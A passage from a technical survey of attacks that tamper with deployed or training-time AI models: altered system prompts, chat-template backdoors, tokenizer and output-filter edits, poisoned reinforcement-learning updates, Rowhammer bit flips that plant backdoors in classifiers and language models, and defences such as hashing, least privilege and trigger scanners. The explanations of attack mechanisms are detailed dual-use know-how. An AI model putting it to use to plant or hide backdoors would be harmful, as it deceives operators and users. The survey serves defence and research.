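An attacker can also change what a model receives or what happens to its answers. The system prompt is text the operator places before each conversation, with instructions such as which subjects to avoid. Editing it changes the model's behaviour for every user who gets that prompt, without changing the model's parameters. OWASP AI Exchange treats system prompts as data added to the model's input, so it classes tampering with them as "augmentation data manipulation". This tampering could arguably also count as direct runtime model poisoning, since that definition includes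 input logic.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began replying to unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorisation, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to the company, the change violated its internal policies and circumvented its review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and add checks so that employees could not change them without review.

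The change was easy to notice because it affected replies to ordinary posts. An instruction that applied only when a rare phrase appeared would have been much harder to detect.

### Poisoned chat templates

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single text a language model receives. It marks which parts come from the operator, the user and the model. Many models come in the GGUF format, which stores the template, the tokenizer and the weights in one file.

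Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, used the template to build a backdoor. Let $m$ be the conversation and $T(m)$ the text that the original template produces. With a trigger phrase $\tau$ and a hidden instruction $\pi$, the altered template produces

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} \pi + T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains } \tau,\\ T(m) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

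where the plus sign means that $\pi$ comes before the rest of the text. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as before. With it, the model receives an instruction that seems to come from the operator, placed ahead of the real system prompt.

The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds. The researchers tested it on 18 models from seven families, using four serving engines. When the trigger was present, the models' average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another test, the hidden instruction made models include the attacker's web addresses in their answers more than 80% of the time. Answers to inputs without the trigger did not get measurably worse.

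This backdoor works because the model follows instructions, so the attacker doesn't have to train anything. Fogel and colleagues suggest that making models better at following instructions may also make them easier to exploit this way. A filter that checks users' messages cannot find the hidden instruction, because the template adds it separately.

The study considers a supply-chain attacker who downloads a model, changes its template and publishes the result under a new entry on a model hub. The altered files passed Hugging Face's automated security scans. An intruder on a production server could make the same edit to a template there, and the change would take effect once the serving software loaded the edited template.

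A hash of the whole GGUF file would reveal the edit, but only to someone with a trustworthy hash to compare it with. Developers often publish only the full-precision weights, which volunteers convert to GGUF, so there may be no developer-approved GGUF file to supply that hash. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct chat templates. Reviewing every template may be feasible, although reviewers would have to distinguish a malicious condition from the many legitimate ones.

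### Tokenizers, output filters and gateways

A language model produces numbers, which the tokenizer turns into text using a table. For example, an insurer's model might answer each claim with "approve" or "reject". If an intruder swaps the two words in the output table, the model still produces the number for "reject" when a claim looks fraudulent, but the insurer's system receives "approve". The intruder has to leave the input table unchanged, because otherwise the model would also receive its instructions with the two words reversed, and the two changes could cancel out.

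An output filter checks the model's answers before the user sees them. Suppose a filter gives each answer a risk score between 0 and 1 and blocks those above 0.8. An intruder who raises the limit to 1 lets every answer through. The intruder could also write a filter that adds a link to the answers or changes an account number in them.

Some organisations route all their model requests through a gateway, a program between their applications and one or more model providers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* describes two flaws in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, which the security company Check Point published in October 2026. Because of a missing permission check, anyone with an account could change the gateway's configuration while it was running and potentially take over the system. An attacker could then probably rewrite prompts and answers,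 or send requests to a different model, without changing the provider's approved model. LiteLLM fixed both flaws in version 1.83.9.

Operators may blame the model for wrong answers that its serving software caused. *New Tool Reveals Hidden Security Risks in AI Systems* (Brachfeld, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Maryland found 16 vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, ten of which the developers had confirmed. Some silently corrupted the answers to other users' requests. The researchers warn that users often mistake such errors for hallucinations, false statements that a model produces by itself. An operator who made the same mistake after an attack on the output logic might retrain or replace an undamaged model.

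### Live updates during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning requires a constant supply of new answers from the model, and developers often use ordinary serving software to produce them. Copies of the model running on this software attempt practice tasks, a reward function scores their answers, and the training machines use the scores to calculate new parameters. The copies then receive these parameters and attempt more tasks.

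SGLang offers three ways to deliver the new parameters. The training system can save a checkpoint to disk, pass the parameters through memory if both programs use the same graphics processors, or broadcast them over a network. In each case, the serving software pauses, loads the new parameters and continues. It can finish a half-written answer with the new version, so the first 300 tokens of an answer might come from version 41 and the last 200 from version 42.

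SGLang can record which model version produced each token, but the label is text supplied with the update rather than computed from the parameters. An attacker who can send an update could therefore give altered parameters the same label as the original ones, such as "42".

In an ordinary live service, an unexpected change to the parameters in memory is a warning sign. But when a training system continually sends legitimate updates to the serving copies, the parameters change routinely and each approved version is soon out of date. A poisoned update then reaches every copy the training system supplies, with no separate release in between.

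Poisoning can also spread in the other direction, from a serving copy to the training system. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, an answer $a$ with reward $R$ changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R - \bar R)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\bar R$ is the average reward and $p_\theta(a)$ is the probability that the model gives this answer. The last factor is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make the answer more likely. Training therefore makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

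Suppose an intruder alters one serving copy so that every program it writes includes a command to download the intruder's script. If the reward function tests only whether the program works, the answer gets a reward of 1. That is above the average of 0.5, so training makes the whole answer more likely, including the extra command. If the reward function penalises unexpected downloads, the answer gets 0, which is below average, and training makes it less likely. The next update will overwrite the intruder's parameters on the serving copy, but it won't undo what the training system has already learned from that copy's answers.

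The intruder in this example tampered with serving software, but this is development-time poisoning because the altered behaviour can end up in the released model. The distinction is even less clear if a company frequently sends updates from training to copies of the model that also serve customers.

An attacker can also target the connection between the two systems. The vLLM project warns that communication between vLLM machines is insecure by default. Some of this traffic uses PyTorch functions that send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere without checks. The project tells operators to put these machines on an isolated network, since an attacker who gets onto that network may be able to interfere with the traffic without first breaking into a training machine.

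## Altering a live model through faults in memory

An attacker who cannot get into the serving software may still be able to change the model's parameters by disturbing the memory that holds them. A tenant on the same machine can attempt this with Rowhammer. The operating system keeps the tenant's programs from accessing the model's data, but Rowhammer bypasses this separation by exploiting the electrical behaviour of the memory chips.

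### How Rowhammer flips bits

A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes it at regular intervals, typically every 64 milliseconds. The capacitors are arranged in rows, and reading any bit switches on the row that contains it. Each time a row switches on and off, the neighbouring rows lose their charge slightly faster. A program that reads the same rows many thousands of times before the next refresh can flip some bits in the neighbouring rows, even though it never writes to them.

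Newer memory is often more prone to bit flips. Lin and colleagues cite tests in which flips appeared after 139,000 activations of a row in DDR3 memory, but after only 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Many chips now track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but they can track only a limited number of rows at once, and researchers have repeatedly got past this protection by spreading the activity over more rows. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) recount in *TFL* that an early attack on the newer DDR5 worked on only one of ten modules, but a later one produced flips reliably.

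Hammering has erratic results at first but becomes predictable if it continues. Roy and colleagues tested three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers and got stable results on all of them after 500 refresh cycles. The share of pages (the 4-kilobyte blocks in which the operating system assigns memory) with vulnerable bits varied from 7.1% on one module to 36.7% on another and 60.9% on the third. An attacker can therefore map the vulnerable bits of one machine in advance, but needs a new map for each additional machine.

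### What one flipped bit does to a parameter

The effect depends on how the software stores the number and on which bit flips. The 32-bit floating-point format divides a number into one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is normally

$$x = (-1)^{s} \times m \times 2^{E-127},$$

where $s$ is the sign bit and $E$ is the whole number in the exponent bits. The fraction bits determine $m$, which is at least 1 and less than 2. A parameter of 0.75 is $1.5 \times 2^{-1}$, so $E$ is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the lowest exponent bit raises $E$ to 127 and doubles the parameter to 1.5. Flipping the highest raises $E$ to 254, which multiplies the parameter by $2^{128}$ and makes it about $2.55 \times 10^{38}$.

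In the 8-bit form, with a step of 0.01, the software stores a parameter of 0.20 as 20, or 00010100 in binary. Flipping the leftmost bit, which determines the sign, changes 20 to −108 and the parameter to −1.08.

| Original parameter | Bit that flips | New parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 32-bit | Lowest fraction bit | 0.75000006 |
| 0.75, 32-bit | Sign bit | −0.75 |
| 0.75, 32-bit | Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 |
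| 0.75, 32-bit | Highest exponent bit | About 2.55 × 10³⁸ |
| 0.20, 8-bit | Lowest bit | 0.21 |
| 0.20, 8-bit | Highest bit below the sign bit | 0.84 |
| 0.20, 8-bit | Sign bit | −1.08 |

In 8-bit form, a single flip can change a parameter by at most 128 steps, or 1.28 in this example, which limits the damage. In floating-point form, one flip can produce a number so large that it overwhelms everything else the network computes. This suits an attacker who wants to break the model, but not one who wants it to seem normal. Yan and colleagues, who developed BitHydra, found that careless flips in language models often led to results that were not valid numbers. Guo's group therefore considered only flips that kept a parameter within the original range of its layer.

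### Backdoors in image classifiers

A moderate change to a parameter, such as from 0.75 to 1.5, can be enough for a backdoor because the attacker also chooses the trigger. Suppose the parameter connects a neuron to the label "bird", and the neuron's output is close to zero for most photographs. Doubling the parameter then hardly affects how the classifier labels those photographs. The attacker designs a patch of pixels that gives this neuron a very large output, and the classifier labels photographs containing the patch as "bird".

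Researchers have greatly reduced the number of bit flips that such a backdoor needs in theory. Roy and colleagues report 84 flips for the TBT attack (2020) and 12 for ProFlip (2021), both on a ResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The designers of these attacks assumed that an attacker could flip any bit in memory.

OneFlip needs to flip only one bit to insert a trojan into a model. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) tested it on 32-bit models with CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets, including one of road signs. The average attack success rate was 99.6%, and accuracy on benign inputs fell by an average of 0.06%.

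ROBBIN, by Roy and colleagues, accounts from the start for the unwanted bit flips that hammering also causes. After the attacker has mapped the victim's memory chips, a program estimates how useful each vulnerable page of memory would be for each page of the model. Taking one model page at a time, it tests the 20 most promising locations by applying all the flips that would occur there to a copy of the model. It keeps the location that raises the attack success rate most without lowering benign accuracy too far.

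Roy's group compared ROBBIN with OneFlip and Don't Knock, a 2023 attack that plans at most one flip per page. They induced the flips in hardware on all three of their memory modules. The models were ResNet-20 and VGG-16, both trained on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Attack | Attack success rate | Benign accuracy | Accuracy before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 8-bit | Don't Knock | 83–87% | 80% on average | 91% |
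| ResNet-20, 8-bit | ROBBIN | About 90% | 85% on average | 91% |
| VGG-16, 8-bit | Don't Knock | 63% | 92% on average | 94% |
| VGG-16, 8-bit | ROBBIN | Over 90% | 91% on average | 94% |
| ResNet-20, 32-bit | OneFlip, on two of the modules | 67% and 83% | 64% and 78% | 90% |
| ResNet-20, 32-bit | ROBBIN | About 90% | About 85% | 90% |
| VGG-16, 32-bit | OneFlip | 70–86% | 53–75% | 93% |
| VGG-16, 32-bit | ROBBIN | Over 90% | Over 85% | 93% |

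OneFlip did well with ResNet-20 on the least vulnerable module, where hammering caused few unwanted flips. On the other two modules, it damaged the model so much that an operator would probably have noticed. Roy's group used the same trigger size and position for every attack, so OneFlip might do somewhat better with its own settings. Even so, the difference from the published 99.6% is large.

An attack can also flip many more bits than the attacker planned. Don't Knock changed 45 to 50 pages of the 8-bit ResNet-20 and caused 100 to 115 flips. On VGG-16, it caused as many as 3,409. ROBBIN caused 70 to 86 flips on ResNet-20 and 201 to 434 on VGG-16. A "one-flip attack" therefore needs a single useful flip but may cause many more.

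ROBBIN's success rates are also due in large part to the trigger. In one test, the attack succeeded 95% of the time on the 8-bit ResNet-20 and 90% on the 32-bit version. With the parameters unchanged, adding the same patch to photographs produced the attacker's label 62% and 49% of the time, so the flips added 33 and 41 percentage points. This baseline matters when comparing attacks, because an attacker who can place such a patch in front of a camera already has a fair chance of fooling the classifier.

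The group also applied ROBBIN to ResNet-50, a larger classifier, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attack success rate was 97.7%, and benign accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.9%. They have not yet tested the method on language models.

### Faults on graphics cards

Most large models run on graphics cards, which have their own memory. In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues found eight vulnerable bits in the four banks, or sections, of memory they hammered on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. They searched for about 30 hours per bank.

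Researchers have used bit flips in memory to sabotage image classifiers whose parameters were stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers. In this format, the highest of the five exponent bits is 0 for any number between -2 and 2. Flipping it turns a parameter of 0.75 into 49,152. Five well-known ImageNet classifiers had an average accuracy of 71% before the attack and 0.08% after one such flip, which is slightly worse than guessing among 1,000 classes.

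These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model. Each attempt moved the model slightly in memory so that the flip hit a different parameter. On average, the models had lost a fifth of their accuracy after two attempts and over 99% of it after eight. The attacker had little need to choose the parameter carefully, since flipping the highest exponent bit does great damage for many parameters. Flips in the fraction bits had almost no effect. None of the eight bits lined up with the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number, so the researchers couldn't do similar damage to 32-bit models.

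The attack left the classifier almost always wrong, which users would soon notice, and it didn't add a backdoor. But Lin's group suggested that an attacker could target page tables instead of parameters, and their later attack, GPUBreach, did so. An entry in a page table gives the location of a block of memory that a program may use. If a bit of that location flips, the program may gain access to a block that belongs to someone else. If that block contains other page-table entries, the attacker can change them with ordinary writes and no further hammering. GPUBreach gave the attacker control of the host machine, and therefore unrestricted write access to the model.

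### Language models

The easiest goal is to make a language model useless. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier attack, SBFA, that needed only one or two bit flips to reduce the scores of several models almost to zero. Making a model do something specific while it otherwise keeps working usually takes more flips.

BitHydra makes answers needlessly long by changing only the parameters that determine how likely the model is to end its answer. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance to ending, 30% to "and" and 10% to "but". If the bit flips reduce the chance of ending to almost nothing, "and" rises to about 75% and "but" to about 25%. "And" is still three times as likely as "but", so the text should stay fairly fluent.

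In ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters, one to four bit flips made the answers to at least 90% of the test prompts run to the limit of 2,048 tokens. A single flip in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model raised the average answer length from 260 tokens to 2,048. The researchers chose the flips using only four prompts, but the flips worked on all 100 test prompts. Some of the long answers also revealed hidden system prompts.

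CogBias, the attack in *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* by Yan and colleagues (July 2026), changes the opinion expressed in a model's answers on a chosen subject. In two examples, the altered model's answers consistently favored Coca-Cola over Pepsi and began to cast doubt on climate change. The researchers counted an answer as a success if its sentiment moved far enough in the intended direction, and the attack succeeded on 59% to 85% of prompts across three models. Without any bit flips, ordinary variation between answers met the same threshold on 9% to 15% of prompts.

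On the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, the attack needed 12 flips. Twelve random flips had a success rate of 19%, so the choice of bits matters. The attack hardly changed the model's opinions of 14 other brands. Training an adapter on 300 biased examples had a success rate of 90%, compared with 85% for the flips, but required a way to load the adapter.

TFL changes a model's answers to particular questions, and the questions themselves serve as triggers. Guo and colleagues made three models give false answers to two questions, for example naming William Henry Harrison as the first US president and Mount Chimborazo as the world's highest mountain. This took 3 to 14 bit flips, depending on the model and number format.

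Answers with a very low probability under the model were harder to produce. Making Qwen3-8B give the invented answers "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon" took 32 bit flips and lowered its score on a mathematics test to 60%, compared with 81% after the attack with more plausible answers. Even with the plausible answers, the 8-bit Qwen3-8B scored 48% on general trivia after TFL, compared with 68% after PrisonBreak, another attack, which flipped 50 bits to weaken the model's safety training. TFL therefore probably damaged many factual answers besides the two it targeted.

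| Attack | Useful flips | Effect | How the researchers produced the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitHydra, Yan and colleagues | 1–4 | 90–100% of answers reach the length limit | Assumed in the main experiments |
| CogBias, Yan and colleagues | 12 on the smallest model | Opinion shifts on 59–85% of prompts | Assumed in the main experiments |
| TFL, Guo and colleagues | 3–14, or 32 for implausible answers | False answers to two chosen questions | Offline search, then hardware flips on a DDR3 machine |

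Guo's group flipped bits in hardware on a machine with two 4-gigabyte memory modules. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes in the 16-bit format they used, so the machine could not have held all of it in memory at once. The test is evidence that such flips are possible, but weaker evidence that the attack works on a complete model in service.

In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that flipping a single bit reduced a language model's accuracy from 73.5% to 0%, and that another single-bit flip made a model recommend exterminating humans. They tested the hardware attack on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and report flipping the chosen bit in about 32 seconds. They call the attack remote, but the attacker logs in to the victim's machine and runs a program there.

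These results warrant caution because the study gives a success rate of 100% in one place and about 96% to 98% in another. It also describes its tests of "single-bit" vulnerability using "500-bit flip units", which makes it unclear how many bits changed. The description of the equipment doesn't identify the memory.

The reported speed is also hard to reconcile with how Rowhammer works. The study defines attack frequency as accesses per unit of time and reports a maximum of 464 per second, for one bit. At that rate, a row would receive only about 30 accesses in the 64 milliseconds between refreshes, whereas published tests of DDR4 needed about 10,000 to flip a bit. The figure may count something else, such as bursts of accesses, but the study doesn't make this clear. SBFA and GPUHammer support the claim that one well-chosen flip can ruin a model, but the claim that an attacker can produce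 harmful answers this way in hardware, within half a minute, needs independent confirmation.

### What the attacker needs in practice

The tenant has to share hardware with the victim, and for GPUHammer both parties' data must be in the same memory bank of the same graphics card. This can happen when a cloud operator lets customers take turns on one card and their data stays in its memory between turns. Lin and colleagues expect their attack to fail if the operator prevents this sharing, either by dividing the card's memory between customers with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature or by giving a customer whole cards through NVIDIA's confidential computing mode. Large language models often need one or more whole cards, so the risk is probably greatest for smaller models on shared cards.

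The attacker usually has to study a copy of the parameters to choose which bits to flip, but the copy may not have to be exact. After the researchers fine-tuned the models with an adapter as a defence, 81% to 94% of answers under BitHydra still ran to the length limit.

In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker knows only the model's architecture. The attacker searches a public model of the same design for parameters that are large and receive strong signals, then flips the corresponding bits in the victim's model. In the 4-bit version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, one flip reduced the score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 39.5% to 23.5%, about the same as guessing. Other models needed up to 24 flips.

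The experiments show that the same flips ruin a model's performance on many tasks, so the attacker doesn't have to know what the victim uses the model for. The experiments are weaker evidence that the flips would also work on separately trained parameters. The researchers also tried to make models choose answer C for every question, but this required examples from the test itself to guide the search. Knowing only the architecture may therefore be enough for sabotage, but a more precise change requires more information.

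The attack also needs vulnerable memory, which depends on the particular hardware. The tests that produced eight flips on the A6000 produced none on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card, though a different pattern of memory accesses might. The A100 and several newer cards also have error correction built into their memory chips. It can hide single flips, but several flips close together can defeat it. On the A6000, error correction is optional, and GPUHammer requires it to be off. The hardware tests of TFL and of the single-bit attack used a computer's main memory, so they don't show that the attacks would work on the graphics cards that usually run large models.

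Finally, the attacker needs some control over where the model's data goes. Guo and colleagues found about 5.5 million bits they could flip on their test machine, about half in each direction. If that count covers all 8 gigabytes of the machine's memory, any particular bit of the model has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of landing on a cell that flips in the direction the attacker wants, and TFL needs at least three bits to land on such cells.

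An attacker who can choose where the victim's data sits in memory has much better odds of flipping a particular bit. A page has 32,768 bits, and if the vulnerable cells are spread evenly, about 84 of the machine's pages have a cell that flips in the right direction at any given position. The attacker only has to get the victim's data into one of those pages. Researchers do this by taking up memory, releasing the page they want the victim to have, and relying on the system to reuse it. Whether this works depends on how soon the software reuses released memory. Lin's group used a memory manager that does so immediately, and left NVIDIA's standard one, which waits longer, for future work.

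ROBBIN met all these conditions, but on a desktop computer that the researchers controlled and with a small classifier whose parameters they knew. A cloud customer would have to meet them on a busy machine, without knowing who else is using it.

### What traces the attack leaves

Roy and colleagues claim that these attacks leave no forensic traces. Their detailed argument covers only the case where an investigator reloads the model before examining it, which produces a clean copy in which a backdoor detector would find nothing. They have not tested whether continuous monitoring of the live model would reveal the attack.

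Until the model reloads, an investigator can detect even a very small change by comparing the parameters in memory with the reference copy. The CogBias study reports that its bit flips escaped a detection method based on parameter statistics, because 12 changed bits hardly affect a layer's averages. An exact comparison would find all 12, along with any unwanted flips.

The location of the flips could also help to identify their cause. Memory errors sometimes occur by accident, so a one-bit difference doesn't prove an attack. But Roy's results show that hammering the same memory for long enough reproduces the same flips. If the system has recorded which physical memory held the parameters, an investigator could hammer that memory and see whether the same bits flip. A match would be strong evidence of Rowhammer, though it wouldn't identify the attacker.

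Error-correcting memory can provide another kind of evidence. Systems that use it usually count the errors they correct or detect, so hammering could show up as a sudden increase in the count. This evidence is unavailable on a card with error correction switched off, and the count misses flips that the error correction doesn't recognise.

Some evidence can remain after a restart. The operator's logs may contain the altered model's answers, which would be noticeably longer and more costly to produce under a BitHydra attack. A backdoor with a rare trigger might leave only a few odd answers. Restarting the service at the first sign of trouble may end the attack but will also destroy the best evidence of it, so it is better to save a copy of the memory first.

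### Faults during fine-tuning

A restart does not remove changes caused by memory faults during training, because the training job continues from the altered parameters and eventually saves the result to disk. The DeepVenom attack uses temporary memory faults during fine-tuning to create a permanent backdoor in this way.

Suppose the company is fine-tuning a version of the sign classifier in which $w$ is −0.12. This is too small to matter, since a stop sign with a redness of 0.9 and a white square still scores 1.48. In 32-bit form, −0.12 is $-1.92 \times 2^{-4}$, so its exponent bits are 01111011. A tenant on the training machine flips the only 0 among the last seven, which multiplies $w$ by 16, to −1.92. The same stop sign now scores −0.32, and the classifier labels it "speed limit".

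Clean photographs contain no white squares, so the rest of the training doesn't correct $w$, and the next checkpoint stores it as −1.92. Even if the memory has no more faults and the tenant leaves, every later version has the backdoor, including the one that becomes the reference copy.

In a real network, clean training might weaken the backdoor, so the attacker might have to repeat the faults. The parameters in memory also change at every training step and soon differ from any public copy, so the attacker's modification has to work despite these differences.

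DeepVenom uses the tenant's technique, but the result is development-time poisoning. The company's training job writes the altered parameters to disk, so the tenant does not need an account with access to the training data, code or checkpoint storage.

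## Controls from data collection to release

Preventing outsiders from tampering with the training data does not stop an engineer from editing a checkpoint, so a developer needs several controls at different points before release. The earliest controls apply to the data, much of which usually comes from outside the organization.

### Checking the training data

A provenance record lists where each part of a dataset came from, who labelled it and how it has changed since. The developer can use it to exclude untrusted sources and to find everything from a source that later turns out to be malicious. OWASP AI Exchange warns that false or incomplete claims limit the value of such records. A data supplier who lies about where some photographs came from may get past this control.

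Hashes help protect data by revealing changes made after the hashes are recorded. They are especially useful for datasets that consist of web addresses, such as LAION-400M, a large list of image links. If the list includes a hash of each image, the developer can discard any image that has changed, including one that an attacker substituted after buying an expired domain. But a poisoned comment that was already on a page when the developer recorded the hash would pass the check. Harmless changes, such as a website recompressing its images, can fail it.

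Filters look for examples that seem out of place. One method, activation clustering, runs the examples through a trained model and groups them by the signals they produce inside it. Stop signs with white squares that are labeled "speed limit" might form a small, separate group. Another method, Reject on Negative Impact, discards examples that make the model less accurate. It can catch sabotage but would probably miss the white-square backdoor, which doesn't change accuracy on images without the square. Filters can also miss poisoned examples that look ordinary, such as the answers Draganov and colleagues used.

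Even a good filter flags far more clean examples than poisoned ones. Suppose a dataset has 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents but also flags 1% of the others. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones. Reading them all would take too long, but deleting them may be acceptable. The remaining 25 poisoned documents would probably be too few for the gibberish attack by Souly and colleagues, which failed with 100. However, the deleted documents may include rare and valuable ones, such as text in an uncommon language. OWASP AI Exchange therefore suggests two thresholds, so that the filter deletes only the most unusual examples and raises an alert for the others it flags.

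OWASP AI Exchange also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. This seems to do little against backdoors, since Souly's group found that using 100 times as much clean data in fine-tuning hardly changed the attack success rate.

Another option is to split the data among several models and ignore any model whose output deviates from the others. Suppose the sign company splits its photographs at random among ten classifiers. An attack with 24 poisoned photographs would succeed against a single classifier, but each of the ten gets only two or three. Three photographs lower $w$ to about −0.25, so a stop sign with a redness of 0.9 and a white square still scores about 1.35. With 300 poisoned photographs, most of the classifiers would learn the backdoor and outvote the rest. The company also has to run ten classifiers on every photograph.

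### Why the cleaning belongs in the training environment

Cleaning can only remove poison that is already in the data. Suppose the sign company blurs its photographs on Monday so that small white squares disappear, then saves them to storage that its data engineers can write to. On Tuesday, someone using a data engineer's account adds 24 photographs with sharp white squares. On Wednesday, the company trains its model on the stored photographs, and the model learns the backdoor even though the blurring worked as intended.

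OWASP AI Exchange recommends separating the training environment from data preparation and applying such controls inside it. Data engineers can then deliver photographs but cannot change them after the blurring, so the 24 photographs would go through the same treatment as the rest. The company can also hash the cleaned dataset and have the training job check the hash before training starts.

With this separation, the company no longer has to trust everyone who prepares the data, but it still has to trust the model engineers and administrators who can write to the training environment.

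### Limiting what insiders can change

Under the principle of least privilege, people and programs get only the access they need for their work. In the training environment, this could mean that only the training job can save checkpoints and nobody can overwrite one. An engineer who can read checkpoints but not write to them could no longer use BadEdit on the company's copy. An administrator could still change the files, and an engineer who controls the training code could make the job save a poisoned checkpoint.

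Requiring a second person to approve changes makes the code harder to tamper with. OWASP AI Exchange recommends that different people write, review and deploy changes to reward functions, agent configuration and similar material. A reviewer has a good chance of noticing a fixed term of $-5q$ in the sign classifier's score. If the ByteDance intern altered training code, as the company alleges, a required approval would have given a colleague the chance to stop the change. But a reviewer cannot judge a list of changed weights by reading it, and may not look inside a third-party library.

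Logs help investigators after an attack. OWASP AI Exchange suggests monitoring for suspicious changes to data, for example outside office hours. The company could also record hashes of the code, configuration, libraries and data used in each training run. If an insider trained the model with altered code and then restored the original, the recorded hash would not match the code in storage. The log should be on a system that other people administer, so that the insider cannot edit it.

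Confidential computing runs the training job in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose contents the rest of the machine should be unable to read or change. OWASP AI Exchange recommends it mainly for hiding data and parameters from model engineers while the job runs. It can also stop a machine's administrator from changing the parameters in memory. It doesn't protect against a poisoned dataset or an altered loss function, because the job runs on whatever data and code the engineers gave it. The hardware can provide an attestation, a signed statement of what software it has loaded, but someone has to compare this with the code the reviewers approved.

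### Repeating the training to check a checkpoint

In principle, a developer could verify a checkpoint by repeating the training from the same data, code and random seed. If the original run occupied 1,000 graphics processors for 30 days, a complete repeat would occupy the same number for another 30 days.

The repeated run would also rarely produce exactly the same parameters, because computers round results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 a second time also leaves the number unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 2 to it gives 16,777,218. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. Each training step starts from the results of the previous one, so tiny differences can grow. Developers can often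 force a fixed order, but this may slow training, and a different processor type or library version can still change the result.

The developer then has to decide how large a difference to accept. Repeating the training without tampering may change nearly all the parameters slightly, while Wang and colleagues' smallest successful edit to a language model changed only 0.02% of its parameters. An insider could try to keep a malicious edit within the accepted range.

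Checking only part of the training run takes less compute. If the job saved 100 checkpoints at equal intervals, repeating one interval takes about 1% of the compute of the full run. But if an insider altered the parameters during a single interval, checking five at random has only a 5% chance of including it. The repeat must also use trusted data and code, or it will reproduce the backdoor.

### Behavioural tests

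Tests of the finished model can catch poisoning from any source, but only if it affects the model's behavior on the test inputs. They detect sabotage more easily than backdoors. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a collection of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each type of attack, the poisoned models' average accuracy on four standard tests differed by at most about 2.5% from that of models fine-tuned on the clean part of the data.

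On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the poisoned models differed from the clean ones by up to 10%. Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign, but a defender who has only the suspect model cannot see them. Even without the trigger, the strongest refusal backdoors made the 8- and 12-billion-parameter models comply with 23% and 45% of harmful requests, respectively, which would give a developer good reason to investigate.

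Because of backdoors that compression activates, the tests should cover the converted release file as well as the checkpoint.

### Scanning a model for its trigger

To find a backdoor with a rare trigger, a scanner usually has to find an input that activates it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft published in February 2026. It uses language models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them.

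The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 settings for choosing the next token. Poisoned models often respond with poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in these outputs and tests fragments of them as triggers. It looks for fragments that the model processes largely separately from the rest of the prompt, that make the output more predictable and that change the usual answer. Finally, it adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and measures how much the answers change. The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

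Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 poisoned ones, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The trigger made 41 of the poisoned models produce a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of them. It also detected five of the other six, which wrote insecure code when triggered. It flagged none of the clean models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false positives are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing 13 in a row. On a model hub, even a much lower rate matters. Suppose a hub has 100,000 models, 100 of them poisoned, and the scanner detects 88% of the poisoned models but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It finds 88 poisoned models and flags 999 clean ones, so reviewers must examine about 11 false alarms for every poisoned model found.

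Searching for triggers requires no knowledge of the attacker's goal, but the final step depends on which behaviour the scanner measures. The researchers wrote one test for repeated identical answers and another for insecure code. A backdoor that uploaded credentials, like the one Pallakonda and colleagues built, would probably need a third test. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends combining it with other defences.

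Triggers based on a topic may be harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model with a Harry Potter backdoor would reveal it in freely generated text. Only one of 512 outputs related to the backdoor, and using that output as a prompt would not have activated it. The test used one setting and 30-token outputs, so it is evidence against relying on such leaks but not a full test of Microsoft's scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the harmful behaviour and looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year. Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

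### Searching for a known behaviour

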